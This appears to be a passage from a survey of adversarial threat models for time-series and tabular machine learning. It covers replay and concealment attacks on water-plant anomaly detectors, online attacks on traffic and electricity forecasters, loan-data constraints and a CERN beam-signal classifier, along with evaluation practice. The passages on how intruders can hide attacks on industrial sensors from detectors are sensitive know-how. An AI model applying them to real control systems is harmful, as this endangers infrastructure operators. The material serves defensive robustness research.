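An attacker who controls every sensor gains nothing from studying the detector, since replay works at least as well as the other attacks and requires no computation. On WADI, however, the detector's recall under replay was 0.07, seven times its false-alarm rate of 0.01, so an operator who tracked the number of alarms during a long attack might notice the increase.

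Replay is much less reliable when the attacker controls only some of the sensors. If replayed readings from yesterday show water flowing through a pump that is off today, the combination is impossible even though each reading is normal by itself. On BATADAL, replaying a chosen subset of sensors raised more alarms than no concealment, unless the subset covered about 95% of the sensors. The choice of sensors also matters, since replaying those of a single controller lowered recall to 0.36. Those sensors probably measure closely related parts of the system, so their replayed readings stay consistent with one another.

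Knowing the detector helps an attacker most when they have little access. On WADI, replaying one controller's sensors barely reduced recall, while the search attack cut it to 0.12. The learned attack falls between the two. It reduced recall to 0.24 with only 16 hours of normal readings from all of WADI's sensors.

The attacker's false readings also have to be values the plant could produce. A pump's status can only be on or off, and the speed sensor of a pump that is off must read zero. Erba and colleagues therefore round and adjust the false readings before sending them. A norm ball around a real reading contains many impossible values, such as a pump that is 10% on, and it leaves out nearly every successful replay.

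Concealment is the better threat model for industrial control if the tester also specifies which sensors the attacker controls. Replayed readings may contain nothing abnormal to detect, so a defender who fears full replay needs evidence from outside the falsified stream, such as a sensor on a separate network.

### Fixed past, unknown future

An attacker who falsifies readings as they arrive has less freedom than most experiments allow. Miermont, Fiandrino and Suarez-Tangil describe three restrictions on such attacks in *On the Effects of Online Black-Box Attacks against Mobile Network Capacity Forecasters*. The attacker cannot change earlier readings, because the forecaster has already used them. The attacker also doesn't know future readings, and so cannot calculate exactly how wrong a forecast will be. Finally, input windows overlap, so each false reading also affects later forecasts.

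For example, suppose a forecaster reads the last six values and a new value arrives every ten minutes. An attacker who falsifies the 12:00 reading affects the six forecasts made from 12:00 to 12:50. If the true 12:10 reading is unexpectedly high, the attacker may regret the 12:00 choice but cannot undo it. An ordinary PGD attack on the 12:50 forecast breaks all these restrictions. It optimizes all six values together, uses the true 13:00 value to calculate the loss, and computes six new values for the next forecast.

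### One false value for each reading

Su and colleagues deal with the overlap. Their attack assigns a single perturbation pₜ to each timestamp and uses it in every window that contains that reading. The perturbation may not exceed a fixed share ε of the true value vₜ:

|pₜ| ≤ ε · |vₜ|

This budget depends on the units. It allows a 2-degree change to a temperature of 20 °C, but a 29-degree change to the same temperature expressed as 293 kelvin. It allows no change to a reading of zero.

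To choose the direction of each change, the attack adds up the gradients from all the windows that contain the reading:

gₜ = Σ over windows i containing t of ∂L(f(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ) / ∂pₜ

Suppose a reading appears in three windows, where raising it slightly would change the loss at rates of +0.5, −0.2 and −0.1. The rates sum to +0.2, so the attack raises the reading everywhere, although this slightly improves two of the three forecasts. Attacking each window separately would raise the reading in the first and lower it in the other two.

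The attack computes one gradient per window, collects the parts that belong to each timestamp and moves every pₜ by a small step. It then repeats the process with the altered series, ten times in the main experiments. Each step also takes account of the earlier sums, a technique called momentum, which makes the direction less erratic. The cost per window is about the same as for PGD. (The published update multiplies each step by vₜ instead of |vₜ|, which would move negative readings the wrong way, so the formula probably contains a slip.)

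Su and colleagues tested the attack on four forecasting networks that read 96 values and predict the next 96. For comparison, they adapted older attacks to the same rule. They computed a perturbation for each window separately, then randomly kept one of the conflicting values for each timestamp. The table shows the average increase in mean squared error when each reading could change by up to 10%. The middle column shows BIM with momentum.

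| Dataset | Adapted PGD | Adapted BIM with momentum | Summed gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETT (electricity transformers) | 4.6% | 6.4% | 10.9% |
| Electricity consumption | 5.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% |
| Traffic (road occupancy) | 1.9% | 3.1% | 9.5% |

The summed gradients did best on every dataset, but the comparison overstates their advantage. In the three-window example, a random choice would lower the reading two times out of three and so reduce the total error. PGD's random starting point also weakens it, whether or not windows overlap. Its ten steps add up to exactly the budget, so a value that starts at −8% and moves up reaches only +2%. If the gradients keep their signs, the values end on average at three quarters of the permitted distance. Consistent with this, PGD achieved 4.6% on ETT, about three quarters of ordinary BIM's 6.3%.

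Su and colleagues also tested one network, TimesNet, on the Traffic data without the rule, so that an attack could give the same reading a different false value in every window. PGD then raised the error by 59.6%, compared with 2.8% under the rule. The strongest of the older attacks raised it by 105% without the rule, while the summed-gradient attack, which obeys the rule, raised it by 15.5%. A tester who attacked each window separately might therefore overestimate the damage by a factor of almost seven, although a better attack under the rule could narrow the gap.

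The attack still breaks another of the restrictions, because the attacker must know future values. The last window that contains a given reading starts with that reading, so its inputs and targets extend 191 steps beyond it. For hourly data, the attacker would need about eight days of future true values to choose one false reading. Someone altering an archive before an analyst runs forecasts on it could have those values, but not someone tampering with a live meter.

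### Choosing when to attack

An attacker on a live stream can also choose when to attack. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who knows the forecaster completely, sees only a limited stretch of recent data and falsifies fewer than 10% of time steps. The forecaster predicts household electricity use one minute ahead and gives an interval that should contain the true value. The attacker strikes when this interval is wider than about 90% of recent ones, using FGSM, BIM or BIM with momentum.

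Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues interpret a wide interval as a sign that the model is confident. A wide interval is usually interpreted as a sign of uncertainty, and the researchers themselves write that the intervals widen when demand is volatile. INTARG therefore attacks when the model is least certain, often at peaks in demand.

They report errors up to 2.42 times as large as those from an attack that ignores the intervals and strikes about as often, not 2.42 times the error on clean data. They also measure the error only at the attacked steps. Suppose the forecaster's normal error is 0.05 at quiet times and 0.20 at peaks, and any attack adds 0.04. The error under attack is then 0.09 at quiet times and 0.24 at peaks, which is 2.7 times as large even though both attacks add the same amount of error.

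In the published results, most of INTARG's advantage may come from choosing steps that the model already predicted badly. On data from 25 houses in Texas, tripling the FGSM budget from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the error at INTARG's chosen steps only from 0.230 to 0.257, while the error under the comparison attack rose from 0.098 to 0.161. If both trends were linear down to a budget of zero, the errors without any attack would be about 0.22 and 0.07. Reporting the clean error at the same steps would settle the question.

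Timing may still matter to an operator, because a forecast error at peak demand can cost more than the same error at night. The selective attack was also harder to detect. On another household dataset with a budget of 0.05, the detector's F1 score for FGSM fell from 0.369 to 0.165. But INTARG does not require a reading to keep the same false value in later windows, so it does not meet all the conditions of a live stream either.

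### Phone traffic

Miermont and colleagues come closest to meeting these conditions. They attack a model that forecasts how much capacity a mobile operator should reserve for each network cell. Their attacker can see a cell's current load, query the model or a substitute, and change only the newest reading. The attacker raises the load by sending extra data and lowers it by disconnecting devices that would otherwise be transmitting.

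At each step, the attacker estimates the next load, tests a fixed increase and a fixed decrease on the forecaster, and chooses whichever should do more harm. If neither should do more harm than the true reading, the attacker leaves it alone. On 10-minute traffic data from Milan, changes of 10% of peak load raised the operator's average loss from 0.13 to 0.31 and the share of forecasts that reserved too little capacity from 2.9% to 10.5%.

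The loss was 3.1 times its normal level when the attacker knew the true future load and 2.4 times when it had only a simulated forecast, so experiments that give the attacker the true values exaggerate the threat. Even the lower figure may be too high, because Miermont and colleagues simulated the forecast by adding random errors to the true values instead of building a traffic forecaster.

The same attack did less harm on a second dataset, where the share of forecasts that reserved too little capacity rose only from 2.3% to 4.4%. The forecasts changed by similar amounts, 17% on average compared with 21% in Milan. The difference in harm came mainly from how much spare capacity the operator had before the attack, since more of the Milan forecasts were only just above actual demand. With loads scaled to the range of the training data, the loss is about 1 for a shortage and zero for a surplus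 of 0.1, and it rises one-for-one with any surplus beyond that. If an attack lowers a forecast by 0.15, a surplus of 0.12 becomes a shortage, and the loss jumps from 0.02 to about 1. With a surplus of 0.30, the same attack would reduce the loss from 0.20 to 0.05, so the attacker would do better to push the forecast up.

Mobile traffic fits a norm budget best of all these settings, because the attacker's devices can send only so much data. That limit is measurable, like the sensor noise on which the CERN team bases its limits. The usual symmetrical range needs adjusting, though, because an attacker can remove only its own traffic. To be able to lower the load by 10% of its peak at any time, it must normally send that much. Compared with the load from honest users alone, the attacker therefore adds between 0% and 20% of the peak. Miermont and colleagues did not test a detector, so we don't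 know how conspicuous these changes would be.

### Electricity meters

A compromised smart meter can report almost any number, so the perturbation need not stay within what its owner's equipment could draw. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who controls some of the meters or communication links that supply a demand forecaster. The attacker can query the forecaster and knows how the defence works, but does not have the forecaster's parameters, its clean training data or the defence's exact settings.

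Shi and colleagues don't state a norm budget, and they test large perturbations. They measure the squared difference between attacked and clean inputs relative to the clean series' variation around its mean. On US regional electricity data, this ratio was 2.4 for one attack and 11.5 for the other, so a typical reading moved by about 1.6 and 3.4 standard deviations, respectively.

An attacker who controls only some meters would find it hard to make changes this large. Suppose a region has a million homes that use 1 kilowatt each on average, and the total varies with a standard deviation of 150 megawatts. Shifting the total by 1.6 standard deviations requires a change of 240 megawatts. An attacker with 10,000 of the meters would have to misreport each one by 24 kilowatts, which any simple check for implausible readings would catch. A realistic budget for regional totals would be the number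 of compromised meters times the largest false reading that would pass such a check.

Shi and colleagues work to a limit of 16 milliseconds, taken from a standard for messages in electrical substations, which is too short for a person to screen the inputs. Their detector combines the outputs of six small models. A repair step then smooths any input the detector rejects, using a similar stretch of the same user's history as a guide. The whole process took 8 milliseconds on average and 14.5 at worst. The best version had an F1 score above 0.91 on all three datasets, and repair removed between 35% and 83% of the squared difference from the clean inputs.

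Repairing suspicious inputs makes false alarms less harmful than discarding them all would. In a test of the repair step, only 2.1% of repaired inputs led to a forecast more than 1% worse than before. But the detector trained on examples of the same two attacks, and neither attack was designed to evade it, even though the threat model lets the attacker know how the defence works. An attacker who used that knowledge might choose a slow drift that looks like a change in the weather or in people's habits.

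Shi and colleagues also tested a defence that uses device error logs instead of the readings. A language-model agent searched the logs from a simulated power grid for signs of an attack and cited the entries that supported each alarm. With labelled examples from a similar grid, it found 14 of 18 attacks and raised 5 false alarms in 30 days. It found four of the five attacks that used replayed measurements to hide a disruption, but only one of the five without the examples. The numbers are small, but they illustrate how an attack can leave traces in the logs when the readings look normal.

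An attacker who controls a single meter is limited more by the need to keep its readings plausible than by any norm, so concealment is the natural threat model. If a forecaster combines many meters, the threat model also needs a limit on how many of them the attacker controls.

### Financial records

The loan applicant whom Ding and colleagues describe cannot edit the bank's records of past transactions. The applicant can change the history only by making new transactions, which cost money and have to be consistent with the account balance.

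Suppose the applicant borrows $500 from a friend and keeps it in the account for 30 days. This raises 30 daily balances by $500, a perturbation with an L2 norm of about $2,700. If the applicant returns the money the next day, only one balance changes and the L2 norm is $500. The smaller perturbation may well look more suspicious, since a brief spike suggests that someone is trying to inflate the balance. The applicant's limits are how much money is available, for how long, and whether the bank's checks would flag the pattern. A spending limit combined with a concealment requirement describes these limits better than a norm bound.

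The usual definitions of norm-bounded and concealed attacks do not fit share prices. A trader who wants to mislead a forecasting model can move the price only by buying or selling, and other traders respond. The attacker chooses the first change but not the ones that follow, so a tester cannot represent the attack by adding a chosen perturbation to a recorded price series. A realistic test would need a model of how the market reacts and a limit on the attacker's money. Market regulators would also look at the trades, which can reveal manipulation even if the prices look normal.

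### What known attackers have done

Most attacks that researchers use as tests require gradients or many queries, but known attackers seem to use neither. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue from real-world evidence that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems. They add that security practitioners have therefore not prioritised defences against adversarial attacks.

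*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to network intrusion detection systems. Outsiders normally cannot see such a system's gradients or send it test queries, and they cannot freely change the measurements it uses because those measurements depend on one another. The paper also cites Apruzzese and colleagues' point that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever using gradients to evade intrusion detection. It argues that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are the more practical threat.

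Incidents in the energy sector fit this pattern. Shi and colleagues cite Industroyer, malware that caused a blackout in 2016 by misusing the communication protocols of grid equipment. They also cite a 2026 warning from US agencies that state-sponsored hackers were exploiting industrial controllers at energy and water facilities. In both cases, the attackers targeted the equipment directly. Stuxnet did falsify sensor readings, but it did so by replaying recorded ones.

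Experiments on water systems suggest that intruders who control every sensor can replay old data, and that those who control the equipment may not need to evade the detector. Optimised attacks are more useful to an intruder who controls only a few sensors but knows the detector well, a combination that may be rare. For a plant operator with limited time, testing against full and partial replay is therefore more urgent than testing against PGD.

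Known incidents are still weak evidence that nobody uses subtler methods, because they exclude any attack that remains concealed. According to Langner, someone submitted a Stuxnet sample to a public malware-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood at the time what it was.

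## How the choice of threat model changes measured robustness

After testers decide which changes an attacker or a noisy sensor could make, they have to specify those changes in the software that runs the attack. If they specify them wrongly, they measure robust accuracy against different changes from the ones they intended. The resulting error can be large. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026), Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues tested one network under several versions of a threat model and measured robust accuracies from 0.095 to 0.919.

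### A network that helps to align crystals

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN uses bent crystals to steer stray particles away from the beam and into an absorber. This guiding effect, called channeling, occurs only within a narrow range of crystal angles. To find the right angle, operators rotate the crystal and watch two beam-loss monitors. When channeling begins, the monitor beside the crystal usually records a fall in losses, while the one at the absorber records a sharp peak.

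A small convolutional network classifies each sliding window of this two-channel signal as channeling, no channeling or "partial well", a weaker effect that operators want to avoid. CERN's *Machine Learning model classifying crystal channeling in operation in CCC* describes how engineers built the network into the software that rotates the crystal and tested it with lead-ion beams. The network labeled 93.9% of 296 test windows correctly.

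The threat here is noise rather than an intruder. Noise could make the network miss the right angle, so that operators have to repeat the scan, or report channeling too early, so that they leave the crystal at a poor angle.

### Budgets taken from measured noise

Fink and colleagues split the noise into two parts. Fluctuations in the beam affect both monitors at once, and each monitor's electronics add noise of their own. The change to channel c at time t is

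δ(t, c) = σ(c) · (0.10 · u(t) + 0.02 · v(t, c)), with every u and v between −1 and 1

σ(c) is the channel's standard deviation within the window. The attacker chooses u, which both channels share, and v, which is separate for each channel. The team set the limits of 0.10 and 0.02 after analysing the noise in normal signals, and considers them a cautious upper bound.

Under the noise model, each channel can move by up to 0.12 standard deviations, but the two movements can differ by at most 0.04 at any moment. An ordinary L∞ ball with a budget of 0.12 would let one channel rise by 0.12 while the other falls by 0.12, a difference of 0.24. This matters because channeling usually moves the two channels in opposite directions, so the ball contains changes that partly imitate or cancel that pattern. The noise model excludes most of these changes.

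### Changes that match no real signal

The software z-normalises each channel of a window and pads the window on the left with zeros to 630 steps before passing it to the network. By default, attack libraries alter the network's input, which here is the normalised and padded window.

After z-normalisation, the readings 1, 3, 1, 3 become −1, 1, −1, 1. If an attack raises the last value to 1.1, the mean is 0.025 instead of 0, so no set of raw readings could have produced that window. Fink and colleagues prove that every L∞ ball around a normalised window, however small, contains impossible inputs like this one.

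Normalising the altered window again produces a window that could occur as input, but it changes the attack. The four values become −1.00, 0.95, −1.00 and 1.05, which halves the increase in the last value and lowers the second. Some attacks are removed completely. For example, raising all four normalised values by 0.1 might fool the network, but a second normalisation would restore the original window exactly.

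Padding causes a similar problem. Sensor noise cannot change the added zeros, because they are not measurements. But the network averages its internal features over all 630 positions before assigning a label, and in a window with 400 real readings, more than a third of those positions are padding. An attack that can alter the padding can therefore influence the label in a way that sensor noise cannot.

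The solution is to include the preprocessing in the gradient calculation. At each step, the software adds the chosen noise to the raw signal, recalculates the mean and standard deviation, normalises the window, restores the zeros and runs the network. The gradient then shows how each u and v affects the final label through all these operations. The attack library only has to keep u and v between −1 and 1, which it can do without modification.

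### One network under six attacks

Fink and colleagues ran PGD from two widely used libraries, Foolbox and ART. They passed each altered window through the real preprocessing and counted the attack as a success only if the label still changed and the alteration passed a validity check.

| Library | What the attack could change | Robust accuracy before checking | After checking |
|---|---|---|---|
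| Foolbox | Shared and separate noise, preprocessing included | 0.794 | 0.794 |
| Foolbox | Any change up to 0.12, preprocessing included | 0.669 | 0.669 |
| Foolbox | Any change up to 0.12 to the normalised input | 0.095 | 0.767 |
| ART | Shared and separate noise, preprocessing included | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| ART | Same noise, but original mean and standard deviation kept | 0.777 | 0.868 |
| ART | Same noise, but padding could change too | 0.716 | 0.919 |

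Someone who ran the naive attack (third row) without a check would conclude that the network withstands noise on fewer than 10% of windows. Under the full noise model (first row), it withstood the attack on 79.4%. Ignoring the preprocessing accounts for about 57 percentage points of the difference, and letting the two channels move independently accounts for about 12.

After checking, the naive result rises to 0.767, which is close to 0.794 only because two errors nearly cancel. First, the check covered the padding and the limit on each channel but not whether the channels moved together, so it accepted changes that the noise model forbids. Second, the naive attack missed many changes that would have fooled the network. The fair comparison is with the attack in the second row, which had the same budget but took account of the preprocessing throughout. It fooled the network on 29 more windows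 than the naive attack did after checking.

The correct benchmark for the ART results is 0.838. Measured robustness was initially too low, at 0.716, because PGD ignored the padding and many of its attacks relied on altered zeros. A check that removed those attacks raised the figure to 0.919, which is too high because PGD would have found other valid attacks if it had been restricted to real readings.

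The two libraries also give different robust accuracies for the full noise model, although the team used the same PGD settings in both. Each figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the lower one, 0.794, is closer to the true value. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, found a much larger difference between libraries in a benchmark of 102 attacks on image classifiers. They scored each attack by how close it came, over a range of budgets, to the best result by any attack. On small colour photographs, a self-adjusting version of PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in ART. They attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function.

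### How much noise the network can withstand

Fink and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on PGD attacks, a form of adversarial training. The table shows the original and fine-tuned networks at three limits on the shared noise. The limit on the separate noise is always a fifth of the shared limit.

| Network | No attack | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.939 | 0.872 | 0.794 | 0.392 |
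| Fine-tuned | 0.943 | 0.919 | 0.862 | 0.578 |

At the main budget, fine-tuning raised robust accuracy from 0.794 to 0.862 without reducing accuracy on clean windows. But the result depends heavily on the noise estimate. If the real noise were twice the team's estimate, the original network's robust accuracy would be half as high, and fine-tuning would raise it by 19 percentage points instead of 7.

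The gain may be somewhat inflated, because the team used PGD for both training and testing. Carlini and colleagues warn that this tends to overestimate robustness, since a network can learn to resist one attack without becoming harder to fool in other ways. Testing the fine-tuned network with a gradient-free attack would help show whether the gain is inflated.

A robust accuracy of 0.862 also does not mean that noise will cause errors in 14% of windows. Suppose the limit on the separate noise is two standard deviations of that noise, and a window has 400 readings. An attack may change all 400 readings by the full limit. Measured in standard deviations, the squares of these changes add up to 1,600. For independent random noise, the total would be about 400 and rarely exceed 500. Such noise would therefore practically never produce the worst case in the permitted set.

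*MiniFool* (2025) describes an attack on classifiers of physics data that penalises improbable changes. The attack searches for a change that moves the classifier's score towards a chosen target, and uses a statistic based on the sum of squares to keep the change plausible given the measured uncertainties. Testers can scale these uncertainties up or down and see how many classifications flip. The penalty seems to model noise better than a hard limit on the change to each value, though it is easier to search within a hard limit.

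Operators at CERN follow the probability of channeling over many windows, so one wrong label may matter little. Fink and colleagues therefore define an adversarial sequence as a run of consecutive wrong labels in which each reading has the same false value in every window that includes it. Su and colleagues also require this consistency in attacks on forecasters. In the CERN team's one test recording, a single perturbation aimed at windows 190 to 205 lowered the probability of channeling throughout and changed the label to partial well. Lasting errors are therefore possible, but neither one recording nor the robust accuracy of single windows is enough to estimate how common they are.

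### Why filtering afterwards is not enough

*FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more extreme case of the filtering problem in financial records, which it treats as separate table rows rather than time series. In its loan data, the monthly payment has to follow from the amount, interest rate and term. A $10,000 loan at 1% a month for 36 months requires payments of $332.14. If an attack raises the amount to $10,500 without changing the payment, the record is invalid because the payment should now be $348.75.

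Researchers attacked a neural network with an L∞ budget of 0.1 and compared ways of enforcing the rules for valid records. When they ignored the rules during the attack and discarded invalid records afterwards, an average of 3.7 successful attacks remained. When the attack recalculated the payment after every step, there were 2,071. When it also left unchanged the fields that a borrower cannot edit, such as credit-bureau records, there were 2,832.3, about a tenth of the test records.

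The published rates imply that the last two versions changed almost the same number of predictions, about 2,830, counting both valid and invalid records. Following the rules therefore hardly reduced the number of predictions the attacker could change. A bank that relied on the filtered result would have thought its model was almost immune to the attack.

Limits on the attacker's access can matter more than rules about valid records. In a dataset of online payments, one rule is that a card cannot be partly Visa and partly Mastercard. An attack that enforced such rules produced 93.7 valid successes on average. Restricting the attack to fields that the attacker could control reduced the average to 4.3, which suggests that the network relied mostly on fields the attacker could not control.

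Other studies suggest that researchers have underestimated attacks designed to obey constraints. *CaFA* (2025) reports an attack on tabular classifiers that succeeded while obeying one standard type of constraint 87.6% of the time, compared with at most 60.0% in earlier work. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that up to 80.3% of generated attacks on network data were invalid, and that enforcing the constraints made most attacks 52% to 99.8% less severe. A drop that large may mean that the classifier is safer than it looked, or that the attacks were badly suited to the constraints.

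Attacks too unrealistic for testing can still be useful in training. Zeng and colleagues trained their loan classifier on attacks that apparently ignored the rules, then tested it against attacks that followed them. The PR-AUC, a score from 0 to 1 for how well a model ranks rare positive cases above the rest, rose from 0.105 to 0.316. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) studied the same question for text, botnets and malware. It found that unrealistic attacks, which take little compute to generate, can protect a model against realistic ones, but only under specific conditions.

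### When the ranking of two models reverses

Suppose an operator has to choose between two classifiers. Model B is easier to fool than Model A, but only B has a detector that screens its inputs. The table shows invented results for a standard attack and for a concealed attack designed with full knowledge of B's detector.

| | Standard attack | Adaptive concealed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which the attack fools A | 40% | 35% |
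| Inputs on which the attack fools B | 85% | 75% |
| Share of those attacks that B's detector stops | 90% | 20% |
| Inputs on which the attack fools B and gets through | 8.5% | 60% |

Comparing only the classifiers favors A. The standard attack fools B's classifier on 85% of inputs but evades the detector on only 10% of those. It therefore succeeds on 8.5% of inputs, which makes B look almost five times as safe as A when the detector is included. The adaptive attack fools B's classifier on 75% of inputs and evades the detector on 80% of those. It succeeds on 60% of inputs, so A is again the better choice.

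The 35% figure understates A's losses, however, because an attacker facing a model without a detector has no reason to conceal the attack and can use the standard one. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as lost if any of the tested attacks succeeds on it. If both attacks fool A on 30% of inputs, only the standard attack does on another 10%, and only the adaptive attack does on another 5%, then A loses 45%. B loses at least 60%, so A is still safer.

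Zeng and colleagues report that filtering out invalid attacks reversed the ranking of three models tested on online payment data with Square Attack, a black-box attack. Before filtering, a neural network had the highest PR-AUC under attack (0.109), followed by an average of several models (0.063) and a set of decision trees (0.037). After filtering, the decision trees scored highest (0.548), followed by the average of several models (0.516) and the neural network (0.432).

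The second ranking is weak evidence of robustness because filtering had removed most of the attacks' effect, so it compared the models on nearly clean data. The network's filtered score was almost the same as its score without any attack (0.433). In a separate test, where the attack itself obeyed the rules and the limits on access, the network scored 0.412 and the averaged model only 0.030. A bank that followed the filtered ranking would have preferred the averaged model to the network.

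### Accuracy at several budgets

Kroll (2025) argues in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification* that time-series results are hard to compare because studies use different budgets, norms and measures of success. One study used a budget of 0.1, while another used values from 0.05 to 0.3. Kroll's benchmark applies an L∞ budget of 0.1 to all 128 UCR datasets. This allows a fair comparison at that budget, but the ranking of two models can reverse at a different budget.

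Carlini et al. and Cinà et al. therefore recommend plotting accuracy against the budget. The curve also helps expose faulty attacks. Accuracy should never rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does, and it should eventually fall to the level of guessing. For example, if all values in a z-normalised dataset lie between −3 and 3, a budget of 3 lets an attacker flatten every series to a line of zeros. If a model still appears to do better than guessing at that budget, the attack was probably faulty.

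A curve cannot show which budgets are realistic or at what point the true label changes. A single curve also cannot combine different distance measures, so an evaluation that includes the DTW-certified results of *Fortifying Time Series* needs a separate axis for them.

### Attacks designed for the defence

Testing a defence against a standard attack with default settings shows only whether the defence stops that attack. Carlini and colleagues consider such a test of very limited use. They ask defenders to work out why existing attacks fail and to change the attack's loss function or method accordingly.

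They also suggest ways to tell whether an attack is working properly. If doubling the number of steps makes it noticeably more successful, the original attack stopped too early. Random noise of the same size should do less damage than the attack. Gradient-free attacks should usually do less damage than gradient-based ones. PGD failed this last check on the US births forecaster that Anand and Pappas tested, so its tiny effect there is not evidence that the forecaster was robust.

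A successful adaptive attack proves that a defence is weak against the stated threat model, but a failed one is weaker evidence of robustness, since someone else may design a better attack. Only a certificate can rule out a successful attack, and only for the budget and inputs it covers.

### Joint success at a fixed false-alarm rate

When a system includes a detector, the evaluation should count the inputs on which an attack fools both the classifier and the detector, because the two separate rates don't show how often this happens. Suppose an attack fools the classifier on half of the inputs and the detector on half. It fools both half the time if these are the same inputs, and never if the two halves don't overlap. The Successfulness score of Sokerin and colleagues combines two separate scores, so it cannot distinguish these cases. By counting joint success, Kim and colleagues found that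 their trend-adaptive attack fools both more often than BIM does.

The false-alarm rate also has to be fixed, because a detector can stop every attack by rejecting every input. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (Bryniarski, Hingun et al., 2021) reports the share of attacks that succeed when the detector's threshold is set to produce a chosen false-alarm rate. A success rate of 94% at 5% false alarms could mean that the attack fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught 6%, or that it fooled the classifier 94% of the time and the detector caught nothing. Either way, the same number of wrong labels gets through. The paper's attack defeated four published image detectors, including one whose designers had reported an attack success rate of 2% at 5% false alarms.

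They also plot the detector's results at every threshold, so operators can look up the results at the false-alarm rate they can tolerate. Neither the plot nor the joint success rate shows how a retrained detector would do, or how many false alarms a particular operator would face for each real attack.

### Feasibility

Researchers often leave out the limits on what an attacker can change. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) found that only 33 of the 53 studies it reviewed considered which fields an attacker could alter. Time-series researchers could similarly state which sensors and time steps an attack may change, what preprocessing follows, and which relationships between channels must hold.

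Zeng and colleagues recommend publishing the number of valid successes alongside the model's scores with and without an attack. That number is most informative when testers apply the rules during the attack's search. If they apply them only afterwards, a high count still proves that the model is vulnerable, but a low count may reflect a poor search.

A feasibility check also detects only violations of the rules it includes. In the CERN study, the check confirmed that the padding was intact and that each channel stayed within its limit. It did not test whether the two channels moved more than 0.04 standard deviations apart, which the noise model also rules out.
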